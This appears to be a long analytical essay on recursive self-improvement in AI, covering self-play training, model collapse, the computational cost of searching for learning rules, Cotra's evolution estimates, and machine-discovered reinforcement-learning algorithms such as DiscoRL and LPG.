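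### Starting from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two networks with random weights instead of a pretrained model. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computable process. The learner is trained to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

Cowsik and colleagues reward a program if learning from its output would move the learner's weights along the line of their recent changes. The idea is that lasting changes reflect structure the learner can use, while the effects of noise tend to cancel out. Rewarding the generator for unpredictable output would fail, because random bytes are the hardest to predict and teach the learner nothing.

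They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without training it on any of them. Its loss followed the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^−α

where C is the amount of computation and E is the level that the loss approaches. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the gap closes, was comparable to the exponents from training directly on natural data. Programs drawn from a fixed distribution like Solomonoff's prior led to much slower improvement.

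This is the best evidence so far that a system can acquire a useful general prior through computation alone. However, Cowsik and colleagues used samples of web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the system wasn't quite free of outside data. A good exponent also doesn't imply a low loss. A learner that has never seen English may detect that a passage repeats itself, but it can't have learned what the words mean or which city is the capital of France.

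### Tasks without a verifier

Most of this work is in or close to programming and mathematics. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which tries to train a detector of false statements in this way, notes that most earlier work used those fields because a program can check the answers.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that self-improving systems rely on. Proof checkers are the most reliable. Running code against tests comes second, since a wrong program may pass incomplete tests. Trained judges, which can be fooled, rank third, and a model's own confidence ranks last. The survey's main finding is that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with better signals.

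The survey calls this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Part of it may come from how people choose research topics. When results are easy to check, experiments are quick and progress is easy to demonstrate, so more successes would appear in those fields even if others offered similar gains. But the survey also describes a more direct test, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round got the answers changing again.

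*Survive or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes between using a verifier to decide which exercises enter the training set and using it to reward answers. Removing the filter on exercises caused an irreversible collapse under every reward scheme in the study. When the reward depended on agreement among the model's own answers, faulty exercises eventually brought higher rewards than sound ones, because the model could most easily give consistent answers to ambiguous questions.

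Skills learned with a verifier carry over somewhat to other tasks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero training raised a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 37% to 53%. But exam questions also have definite answers, so this is weak evidence that the training would help with tasks like writing a persuasive letter or choosing a research topic.

*G-Zero* (2026) tackles open-ended tasks directly by replacing the verifier with an internal score of how hard a question is and how much a hint helps. The paper concludes that models can improve "using only intrinsic feedback". This is possible because a model may have knowledge that it doesn't use until it is given a hint. It is less clear how the method could correct a mistaken belief that is also built into the hints.

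### Model collapse and Zenil's argument

The danger is clearest when a model trains on its own unfiltered output. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024, as a process in which successive models gradually lose the diversity of the original data, starting with whatever is rare in it.

To see why, imagine a bag of 50 red and 50 blue marbles. Somebody draws a marble, notes its colour and puts it back, 100 times over. They fill a new bag with marbles in the colours they noted, perhaps 53 red and 47 blue, and repeat the procedure with that bag. Nothing pulls the numbers back towards 50, so eventually only one colour remains. With each new bag, the chance that two draws differ in colour is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of draws used to fill the bag. With 100 draws per bag, that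 chance drops from 50% to about 18% after 100 new bags.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and colleagues, uses this mathematics and also explains why real data help. If each new model trains on a mixture, with a share α from the original source and the rest from the previous model, the difference between model and source is multiplied by 1 − α each generation. With 10% real data, less than a tenth of the original difference is left after 22 generations. Experiments also show that keeping the old data alongside the new can prevent the collapse that follows when synthetic data replace the old data.

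An earlier version of Zenil's argument, which the July survey describes, held that a system must degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now consider this too strong, because the error still vanishes if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Half of the error remains forever if the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The outcome therefore depends on the total amount of correction, and the model must also draw enough samples at each step to keep random errors small.

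Their remaining argument is about imitation. Let Q be the distribution of one model's outputs and R that of its successor. If the successor trains only to predict those outputs, its expected loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

The first term is fixed, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when R equals Q. The ideal successor is therefore an exact copy of Q, and any difference from Q is an error that we have no reason to expect to be an improvement.

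The proof is sound, but it assumes that imitation is the only aim and that the training data are a faithful sample of the model's outputs. Absolute Zero breaks the first assumption because it uses Python to determine which answers earn a reward. Zenil and colleagues agree that, for this reason, the argument doesn't apply to self-play and proof checking. The second assumption is also easy to break. The July survey cites work in which a model became better at programming by training on its own unchecked answers, after the researchers changed the sampling to cut out its less likely choices. The criterion was the model's own probabilities, and nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

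So the argument rules out only a very simple kind of self-improvement. It also doesn't explain why systems with a verifier fail. Absolute Zero declined after more rounds even though Python checked its answers. The July survey reports that in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), the performance of models learning to program improved and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although their reward depended on actually testing the code. A reliable verifier prevents a system from learning wrong answers, but it doesn't ensure that the system keeps exploring.

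### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind gives a more hopeful account. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a closed system that takes in nothing from outside, while an observer who cannot intervene judges its performance. He argues that the system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

- **Feedback:** its internal signals are informative enough, and continue to match what the observer cares about.
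- **Coverage:** it keeps generating a wide enough range of experience.
- **Scale:** it has enough capacity, computing power and time.

His example is an imaginary system that contains Lean, a stock of theorems and conjectures, and an agent that earns a point for each new proof. The agent invents lemmas, proves them and builds on them until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

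Schaul's conditions are useful for sorting the failures. R-Zero's feedback could be wrong because it came from the solver's most common answer. The Conjecturer without a Guide had perfect feedback on proofs but covered the wrong problems. But the conditions explain little, because "enough" means whatever turns out to be sufficient. Schaul also admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, and that no current method of training language models meets the feedback condition in general.

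He proposes having the system play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. Another critic would only have to judge which games are worth playing, which is easier than scoring every sentence, but somebody still has to make that critic reliable.

Schaul sets aside the third condition, arguing that computing power keeps growing. But that condition is the main issue for premise 1. Universal search also succeeds with unlimited computing power, so a closed system that could eventually learn anything might still be far too slow to matter.

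### Better skills with the same learning rule

In all the experiments above, people chose the learning algorithm, and it stayed the same throughout. Training made the Absolute Zero Reasoner better at programming and mathematics but did not improve the rule that adjusted its weights. Zhao and colleagues tested what it could do, not how quickly it could learn a new subject. The July survey describes a similar problem in companies that repeatedly retrain a model. Each round improves the model's behaviour but not the method used to train it in the next round.

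These systems have made some progress at the meta-level. A better Conjecturer chooses more useful exercises, which helps the Solver learn. Cowsik and colleagues' learner also acquired a limited learning procedure. Given several examples of an unfamiliar task, it could often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. This gain in the ability to learn came from self-made data, but the learner can use the procedure only on material it is currently reading. AdamW, a standard method that people designed, makes the lasting changes to its weights, and the system had no way to replace it.

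## In what sense optimising an optimiser is harder

In the self-training experiments, people chose the learning rule and the system only practised. The standard objection to having an AI search for its own learning rule is that improving an optimiser is usually harder than solving the problems it is meant for. "Harder" could mean that each test takes more computation, that there are more candidates to search through, that a good answer must meet a stricter condition, or that the test results are less reliable. The objection is correct in only some of these senses.

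### The two problems written out

An object-level optimiser searches for the x that makes a function f(x) as small as possible. For a chess-playing network, x is the list of its weights, and f(x) measures how badly it plays with them.

At the meta-level, the unknown is a rule θ. The rule starts from some initial x and changes it step by step. After N steps it arrives at x_N(θ, f), which depends on both the rule and the problem. The aim is to find the rule with the smallest

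F(θ) = E[f(x_N(θ, f))]

where E is the average over problems f drawn from some collection D. Whoever chooses D is assuming something about which problems the rule will meet, so Wolpert's unwritten assumption about the world comes in here. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, use nearly the same formula to train small neural networks that train other neural networks. They add up the loss over all N steps instead of taking only the last one, so a rule also scores better if it learns quickly.

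In a simple case, each problem is to find the lowest point of a parabola, f(x) = a(x − c)²/2, where c is the position of the lowest point and a measures how sharply the curve bends. The optimiser is gradient descent, which moves x downhill by θ times the slope at each step. The slope at x is a(x − c), so each step multiplies x − c by 1 − θa. The meta-level problem is to choose one number, the step size θ.

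### The cost of one test

A computer can evaluate f once by playing a few games or predicting one batch of text, but to evaluate F once, it has to run the training rule for N steps on each of several problems. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) tested a machine-made training rule on a run of 50,000 steps. Scoring one rule with runs of that length on 50 problems would take 2.5 million steps of ordinary training.

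The amount of computation required limits what researchers can find out. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding rules for reinforcement learning, where every test also needs a simulated environment. The researchers ran each search only once, as is standard in the field, because repeating it with different random numbers would have taken too much computation.

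The computation needed also depends on how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calls this the effective horizon length. Her report estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. With the methods of 2020, her median estimate is about 10^31 arithmetic operations if the horizon is typically half a minute, and about 10^38 if it is typically a year. These are rough guesses, but the ten-million-fold difference between them comes entirely from slower feedback. The skill of learning efficiently probably has a long horizon, because a learner needs time to show how well it learns.

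### The size of the search

Optimising an optimiser often means searching a smaller space than training a model does. Two of the learning rules that Goldie and colleagues studied are neural networks, one with about 1,000 weights and the other with about 200,000. The language models that Moudgil and colleagues trained have between 30 million and 1.3 billion weights. If difficulty depended only on the number of weights, finding a learning rule would be easier than training a language model.

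But the number of unknowns is a poor guide to difficulty. When a computer trains a network, it can use calculus to work out which way to adjust every weight, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network. This makes it practical to search a space with a billion dimensions. Calculus can't guide a search through short programs in this way, because changing one symbol can turn a good program into a useless one. According to Goldie and colleagues, the search that discovered Lion, a fairly simple training rule, evaluated 30,000 functions in a single run, even though it started from rules that people had designed.

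### One answer or a rule for every case

The two problems also differ in logical form. Solving the object-level problem requires only an x that is good for a given f, whereas solving the strictest version of the meta-level problem requires a single θ that leads to a good x for every f in D.

The words "for every" make the claim much harder to check. We can test a proposed answer for one f on that f, but a rule that has worked on a thousand problems may fail on the next. Complexity theorists make this difference precise. If each check is quick, problems of the form "there is an x" belong to NP. Problems of the form "there is a θ such that for every f" belong to a class that contains all of NP and, most experts believe, harder problems too. If P equals NP, the two classes are the same. When θ can be any program and the inputs are unlimited, no general procedure can decide whether one rule is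 better than another.

A single rule for every case is also a compromise. If every parabola has a = 1, a step size of 1 reaches the lowest point in one step. If a can be anything from 1 to 10, no single step size does that for all of them. The safest choice is 2/11. On the gentlest and sharpest curves, each step of that size still leaves about 82% of the distance to the lowest point.

In practice, though, a self-improving system only has to find a rule that is better than its current one on most of the problems it meets, so it doesn't need the strict version. It can estimate from a sample whether a new rule is better. The difficulty is then statistical, because a guarantee would take far more than 50 independent tasks, as it would in Davidson's plan for testing transfer.

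### Signals from long training runs

Over a long run, a small difference between two rules can lead to an enormous difference in their results. On a parabola with a = 1, step sizes of 1.9 and 2.1 both make x jump from one side of the lowest point to the other, but x gets 10% closer each time with 1.9 and 10% further away with 2.1. After 10 steps, the distances from the lowest point are 0.35 and 2.6 times the original. After 100 steps, they are about 0.00003 and 14,000 times the original.

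The slope of F is therefore almost zero for some values of θ and huge for others, which makes it a bad guide to better rules. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem in neural networks. Every error a rule makes changes the starting point for all later steps, so errors compound and a run is much more likely to go wrong at the end than at the beginning. When that happens, the search receives a huge, erratic signal, and the effects can persist even after the run recovers.

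One remedy is to nudge the rule at random in opposite directions and see which version does better, instead of using calculus, but this takes many runs. Another is to judge the rule over short stretches, but Goldie and colleagues note that this causes bias. If the data are noisy, for example, a rule that shrinks its step size early will look good after 50 steps, because small steps average out the noise, but it may make hardly any progress over the next 50,000. Some newer methods carry information from one stretch to the next to remove this bias.

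Huang and colleagues tried to spend more of the search on the difficult later part of each run. They saved the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before it stalled or went wrong, and started many later tests from there. When they did this aggressively, the search became unstable and sometimes collapsed. They stabilised it by first training the new optimiser to imitate one that people had designed, then gradually letting it diverge. So the search for a better optimiser worked best when it started from a good one that people had already developed.

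### One problem, solved once

Suppose that there is only one f, and nobody will ever need to solve another problem like it. Let C be the cost of the cheapest possible way to solve it, S the cost of searching for a better rule, and R the cost of running that rule on f. Searching for a rule and then running it is itself a way to solve f, so

S + R ≥ C

However clever the search for a rule is, the computation it uses counts towards the total, which by definition can't be less than the minimum needed to solve the problem.

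For a single parabola, for example, the ideal step size is 1/a, so choosing it requires finding a. Measuring the slope at two points gives a. But the slope changes along a straight line that crosses zero at c, so the same two measurements also give c, which is the answer. Anybody who knows enough to choose the ideal step size for this curve can therefore calculate c directly, without taking any steps.

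The inequality allows a search for a better method to be worthwhile, because C is the time the fastest possible method would take, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Suppose the best known method would take 1,000 days, and ten days of thinking produce one that takes 100. The total is 110 days, so the search is worthwhile even for a single problem. The inequality still holds, since it implies only that C is at most 110 days.

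The third step of the objection was that a system which can't solve the object-level problem with little compute can't solve the meta-level one with little compute either. A version of this is correct for a single problem. If every way of solving the problem takes a lot of compute, then finding a rule and running it also takes a lot in total. But most of that compute can go to either finding the rule or running it. With Levin search, for instance, the compute needed to find the rule (S) is tiny and the compute needed to run it (R) is astronomical.

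Deciding how long to look for a better method before starting work also takes effort. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses this as a regress problem. Once a theory of rational choice allows for the limits of a mind, the mind has to decide how to decide, then how to make that decision, and so on. Every real system has to stop at some point and use a method it has not examined.

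### Spreading the cost over many uses

Learning rules are rarely for one problem. The main reply to the objection is amortisation, which means spreading the one-off cost of finding a better method over all its later uses. If the search costs S, an ordinary run costs c, and the new rule saves a fraction s of each run, the search pays for itself after

K = S / (s × c)

runs. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate rules on 50 tasks each, and each test takes one GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) a full day. The search costs 1,000 × 50 × 1 = 50,000 GPU-days. If the winning rule halves the cost of a run, each later run of the same size saves half a GPU-day, so the company breaks even after 100,000 runs.

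The company breaks even once it has used the rule for training that would otherwise have taken a total of 100,000 GPU-days, however many runs that involves. If the rule saves the same fraction on larger runs, ten runs of 10,000 GPU-days are enough, or one of 100,000, which is a day's work for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. The company can therefore break even on a search over small problems after a single large run, provided the rule still works at that size.

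A machine-made optimiser may not save as much computing as it took to find. VeLO, one such rule for training neural networks, took 4,000 months of computing on one of Google's AI chips to find. Moudgil and colleagues say one could argue that later savings would partly or fully offset this. But VeLO's advantage didn't extend to large language models, where most of the savings would have been.

When a rule does transfer, it can also reduce the compute needed for the next search. If the next 1,000 candidates are variations on the winner, their test runs should take about half as long, so testing them all takes about 25,000 GPU-days instead of 50,000. This is the recursive step in recursive self-improvement. Faster testing doesn't guarantee that the new candidates include another rule as good. Premise 4 covers that question.

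Amortisation becomes less effective at higher levels, however. Suppose the company wants a better way of searching for rules. Comparing 1,000 search methods by running one full search with each would take 50 million GPU-days. A method that halved the compute needed for a search would save 25,000 GPU-days each time, so the company would need to run 2,000 more searches to recover the compute it had used. A company may train a huge number of networks with one rule, but it will probably never search for a new rule 2,000 times. This is a practical reason for stopping Thorstad's regress after a level or two, at least when every level works by brute-force testing.

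### Smaller tests and better guesses

Few researchers would run 50,000 full tests. They can test rules on small networks, stop unpromising runs early, and try only candidates they have some reason to think will work. The table assumes that a small test counts as a hundredth of a full one, that early stopping gives every candidate a tenth of its run and finishes only the best tenth of the candidates, and that informed guesses cut the number of candidates from 1,000 to 30.

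| How the company searches | Cost in GPU-days | One-GPU-day runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, full tests | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Early stopping | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| Informed guesses | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Small tests | 500 | 1,000 |
| All three together | about 3 | about 6 |

Together, the three shortcuts cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 17,000. The second step of the objection is still true, because the company has to train networks to compare rules, but after that reduction it hardly matters.

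The table assumes that every search finds a rule that halves the cost of training, and each shortcut makes this less certain. Small tests help only if the rule that wins on small networks also wins on large ones. Moudgil and colleagues provide some evidence that this can happen. They found a rule in 4.5 GPU-hours using tiny pictures, and it then trained a language model a million times larger than its practice tasks. Early stopping risks favouring rules that start well over rules that would finish better.

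Informed guesses depend on what the guesser already knows. Goldie and colleagues report that when a language model proposes new training rules, the search usually tests only tens of candidates, and some of the rules found in their own experiments worked well on unfamiliar tasks. But this method needs a good rule to start from. For one kind of rule they found no suitable one in the literature, so they left the language model out of that comparison. The model failed badly on another rule that had many unusual inputs, and many of its proposals produced errors. In a related test that started from Adam, a standard training rule, its best proposal was very similar to Adam.

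Informed guessing weakens the objection in a way that tests needing less compute don't, because guessing well is an object-level skill. A system that has learned a lot of mathematics and programming can use that skill to propose better learning rules, so it needs fewer tests. A weak system lacks the skill and has to use something like the first row of the table. This supports Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement does nothing below some level of ability and starts to work above it. It doesn't show where that level is, or that the guesses stay good once the system moves beyond what people have published.

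Small gains are also much harder to find than large ones, because training runs vary by chance. Suppose the compute needed for a run varies by about 10% by chance, and all 1,000 rules are equally good. Averaged over 50 tasks, a rule's score still varies by about 1.4%, and the luckiest of the 1,000 will typically look 4.6% better than average. In a search of this size, a rule that halved the compute needed for training would be easy to recognise, but a real gain of 5% couldn't be reliably distinguished from luck.

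The company needs four times as many tests to detect a gain half as large with the same confidence. Each later run saves only half as much, so breaking even takes eight times as many runs, or a thousand times as many if the gain is ten times smaller. When noise is the main obstacle, amortisation therefore works well for a few big improvements but poorly for a long series of small ones.

### What evolution cost

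Both sides of the dispute appeal to evolution, an optimiser that produced other optimisers. Its outer loop changes genes over generations. In the inner loop, each animal learns during its life, and what it learns is lost when it dies unless it can teach others.

Cotra estimated how much computation each loop takes by treating brains as computers. She assumed that a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations.

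To estimate evolution's computation, she counted from the first animals with neurons, around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Most of our ancestors over that time were tiny, so she took a nematode worm as typical, at about 10,000 operations a second, and assumed that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any moment. Together they did 10^25 operations a second, for a total of 10^41. By this estimate, the outer loop used 10^17 times as much computation as one lifetime in the inner loop.

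About 100 billion people have ever lived. If all of evolution's computation is divided among them, each person's share is 10^30 operations, a million times more than a brain performs in 32 years. Viewed purely as a search for human brains, evolution is nowhere near breaking even. This comparison isn't quite fair, since evolution was not searching for human brains. But it supports the critics in one respect, because an outer loop that learns only from who survives can use vastly more computation than the learning it makes possible.

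The figure of 10^41 could be far too high or far too low, and Cotra says she did not investigate its parts very thoroughly. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. It also counts only what happened inside animals, but a simulated evolution would have to reproduce their environment too. On the other hand, Cotra expects people could easily improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations and a less noisy measure of success.

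Her forecasts of when such training would become affordable have not held up as well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated how quickly effective computing power would grow. That error affects her dates but not her comparison between evolution and a lifetime.

AI developers have never had close to 10^41 operations available. The research group Epoch AI notes in its summary of Cotra's report that training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, so people evidently found good learning rules without a search on evolution's scale. But evolution had already produced those people's brains, and their systems learned from text that humans had written. We therefore can't infer from the history of AI how much computation the search would take from scratch. This may not matter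 for a self-improving AI, because it would also start with what human brains have produced.

### A simple process and a small genome

In the essay with the car example, Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from evolution, that the object level is more complicated than the meta-level. Natural selection, the meta-level, consists of little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction, while the anatomy of a cat, at the object level, is immensely complicated. He thinks that even the major changes to the process, such as sex and the separation of stored information from the machinery that uses it, are ideas a good programmer would have in the first ten minutes. So the meta-level need not be harder to understand or write down than the object level.

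The human genome supports this view. It holds about 750 megabytes of information, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. A description of the brain with only one bit per synapse would be more than 10,000 times as long as the genome. Cotra's explanation is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, not among all possible large brains. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, so a much more capable learner doesn't seem to need a longer description.

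But a short answer can take a great deal of computation to find, as the slowness of Levin search shows. The genome is short, yet Cotra estimates that finding it took 10^41 operations. The genome's small size is a good argument for premise 1, because it suggests that a simple learning algorithm must exist, but premise 2 still needs a separate argument.

Cotra considered whether a better search than evolution could find something as compact as the genome with less computation. Her genome hypothesis assumes that an AI has as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and that each piece of feedback takes between one and 32 years of experience. Her median estimate under this hypothesis is about 3 × 10^33 operations, some 30 million times fewer than evolution's total. Epoch AI explains that this reduction depends on a much more efficient search than evolution's, one that uses gradients to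 work out whether to raise or lower each number.

She doubted that researchers could design such an AI quickly. Each number would have to control millions of operations a second, compared with about 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and nobody knew whether gradients would work in such a space. She also argued that, if the estimate were right, training an AI to learn new video games as quickly as a person might have cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had such an AI in 2020. This argument is weaker now because large language models can learn some new tasks from a few examples. But the best of them have far more than 750 million weights, so they don't confirm the hypothesis.

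### Slow tests and fast learners

Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why the outer loop needs so many trials and what it is good for. He imagines a business owner who makes millions or billions of decisions and gets only one bit of feedback on all of them, which is whether the business goes bankrupt. If it does, the cause might be the accountant, the location or bad luck. The only general solution is to run a great many businesses and see which ones survive, as evolution does with animals.

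A search needs fewer trials if it can trace a result back to its causes. Gwern compares three ways of learning to play simple games. An evolutionary method changes whole networks at random and keeps those that score well. Policy-gradient methods work out how each weight affected the choice of moves, and need a third to a tenth as many games, or fewer on harder problems. The third, PILCO, also builds a model of the game and follows the effects of each action through it. It can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it can't handle problems much more complicated than this.

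A self-improving AI could inspect its own code and record everything that happens in a training run. When a change to its learning rule fails, it might find out why, which would teach it more than a score alone. It can also copy itself exactly, so it would keep every improvement it found. Gwern argues that companies, by contrast, don't evolve as animals do, because a successful company can't reproduce whatever made it successful.

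Fast learning can also go wrong while appearing to do well, because the inner learner optimises for goals only indirectly related to what the outer loop selects for. Gwern's example is a system from Google DeepMind that learned to play capture the flag in a Quake video game. Each agent learned quickly from points it earned during a match, but an agent can collect points and still lose. A slower process therefore compared 30 agents by how often they won, replaced the worst with altered copies of the best, and adjusted how much each kind of point counted.

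Amortisation takes the same form in Gwern's account, where the slow loop does the work of learning habits once and the fast learner can then use them with little computation. For example, an agent might be in a maze with two arms, where the reward moves between them at random times. To choose perfectly, the agent would have to consider every possible sequence of future observations at each step. A network trained on many such mazes can learn a much simpler rule, such as switching arms after a certain number of failures. This rule is nearly as good and takes almost no computation, but it could fail if the reward started to follow a different pattern, and the network might need more training to replace it.

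An AI that tests learning rules on small networks and short runs also relies on habits of this kind. They can eliminate most of the computation needed for the search, but the AI still needs some full-sized training runs to find out when they stop working.

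## Learning algorithms discovered by machines

Several groups have had computers search for learning rules by using candidate rules to train networks, which, according to the objection, should require too much computing. In the most ambitious attempt, Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, a computer started from a random rule and found one that trains agents to play video games better than the rules people had written. The search used far less computing than evolution did. How well the rule works on problems unlike those games is less clear.

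### How DiscoRL works

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, sometimes receives a reward, and changes its network to earn more. People have written many rules for this. Most have the agent predict how much reward it can expect from its current position, then make it more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than predicted. In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a search meant to let a machine work out what else is worth predicting and how to learn from it. The search repeats five steps.

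1. Each agent's network outputs a probability for every possible action. It also outputs a list of extra numbers that nobody has given a meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, reads what the agent did, what rewards it got and what it predicted. It then sets targets for the agent's outputs.
3. The agent's weights shift to bring its outputs closer to those targets.
4. After some of these updates, the system estimates how well the agent now plays. It works back through the updates to find how each weight in the meta-network should change to make the agent play better. This is the meta-gradient.
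5. The system combines the meta-gradients from a large population of agents, each in its own game, and adjusts the meta-network.

Suppose a game has two buttons. The left one gives a point, the right one gives nothing, and an agent presses each with 50% probability. It presses left and gets a point. The untrained meta-network sets a target of 30% for the left button, and the agent's probability of pressing left moves a tenth of the way there, to 48%. With a target of 40%, it would have moved only to 49%. The higher target would have led to a better score, so the meta-gradient pushes the meta-network towards higher targets after a reward. Another agent is playing a game in which the right button gives the point, so the meta-network can't succeed by always favouring the left. Favouring whichever button earned the point works in both games.

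To put this generally, let x be the agent's weights, θ the meta-network's weights, and u the change that the rule makes. One update gives x′ = x + u(x, θ). If J is the reward the agent can then expect,

dJ/dθ = dJ/dx′ × dx′/dθ

Existing reinforcement-learning methods can estimate the first factor, how the agent's weights affect its score, so the outer loop still uses rules designed by people. Computing the second factor, how the meta-network affects the agent's weights, requires working back through the update itself. With many updates in a row, the computer has to store or recompute a long chain of these factors. Oh and colleagues used several memory-saving techniques to do this for hundreds of agents at once.

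The finished rule uses some of the extra outputs to predict large rewards and changes in the agent's uncertainty about its next actions, although nobody programmed it to predict either.

### Scores, transfer and cost

The search tuned the first version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. New agents that learned with it scored 13.86, according to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). On the usual scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few very high results can't inflate it. No earlier human-designed rule had done as well on this benchmark. But this is weak evidence of generality, because the agents were tested on the same games used to tune the rule.

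The better evidence comes from games not used in the search. Oh and colleagues used Disco57, unchanged, to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both sets to the original 57 games and ran a new search, which produced Disco103. They tested both versions on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These games look nothing like Atari games and have different controls, yet the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks. Disco103 did better than Disco57, and performance rose with the number, variety and complexity of the training games. The rule also worked on agents with far more weights and data than those in the search.

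*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, or 14 years of work for one core. It also reports that Disco57 needed about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total. A person would have to play each game non-stop for between four and fifteen months to take that many steps, depending on whether a step means one frame or four.

If the rule halved the computing needed to train an agent, it would save as much computing as the search used once people had applied it to training that would otherwise have taken about 250,000 core-hours. A large company could reach that total quickly, but only if it did enough reinforcement learning of a kind the rule suits. The 60 hours also don't include the years of research it took to design the search.

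DiscoRL needed no environmental interaction in the sense of premise 3, because the games are programs that the system could run itself. But people had built all 103 games, either to entertain players or to test AI, so the collection reflects a lot of human judgement about which problems are worth learning from.

### A rule learned on toy tasks

Five years earlier, several of the same researchers had tried a similar search on much simpler tasks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used 15 toy problems to find a rule called LPG. In ten of them, an agent moved around a small grid and collected objects, some of which were better avoided. In the other five, the agent's first action determined a reward that arrived only at the end.

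LPG's training was simple and included no Atari games, yet agents that learned with it reached superhuman scores on 14 of them. This is impressive transfer. But LPG still performed worse than A2C, a standard human-designed rule, and someone had to choose settings such as the step size for each new game. So the benefits of using LPG probably haven't made up for the resources spent finding it.

The search had also rediscovered a central idea of the field, predicting future reward. Nobody had built this into LPG, but the researchers could recover accurate estimates of future reward from its 30 unlabelled outputs.

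LPG did better than A2C on most of the toy tasks. The researchers concluded that their search had found a rule better than the policy-gradient method used to run the search. This is a small but real case of an optimiser producing a better optimiser, at least for those tasks. The old method stayed in the outer loop throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether LPG would have been any better at finding the next rule.

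As with DiscoRL, more training tasks led to better transfer, and the tasks with delayed rewards helped a lot. Larger and more varied sets of games probably explain part of the progress from LPG to DiscoRL, but it's hard to say how much, because DiscoRL also had a different design and ran on a much larger scale.

### Games made of random networks

If varied games lead to better rules, a self-improving AI might generate millions of its own games. Gaspard tried a small version of this in November 2026, using DiscoRL's method but replacing the human-designed games with random neural networks. The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers, and the agent has four possible actions. A network with random weights computes the next state. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the output of a second random network, and the other half is a third random network's score for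 the new state.

Gaspard trained one rule on sixteen of these games, using about 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps. On those sixteen games and four others of the same kind, new agents learning with the finished rule closed around 90% or more of the gap between random play and DQN, a human-designed rule from 2015. The table shows average scores on six human-designed games after 4 million steps of learning.

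| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's rule beat the untrained one on every game, so what a rule learns from random networks can carry over to games people play. But it lost to DQN on every game, and some of its gains were unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents with the untrained rule.

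Disco103, which had taken much more computing, lost to DQN on four of the six games. The conditions were unusual for it, because the agents were small, read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for only a few million steps, whereas DiscoRL's agents had trained for 20 to 200 million. With only five agents per game, some of the differences may also be due to chance. Even so, a rule that works across very different games can lose much of its advantage when the agents are smaller and the training is shorter, and a general-purpose rule would have to work well under those conditions too.

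Gaspard's experiment also relied on an existing algorithm. Most random networks make poor games, so Gaspard kept only the games in which a close relative of DQN learned to beat simple patterns of button presses. A human-designed rule therefore determined which games counted as learnable. A system without such a rule would have needed another way to choose games.

### Architecture search and VeLO

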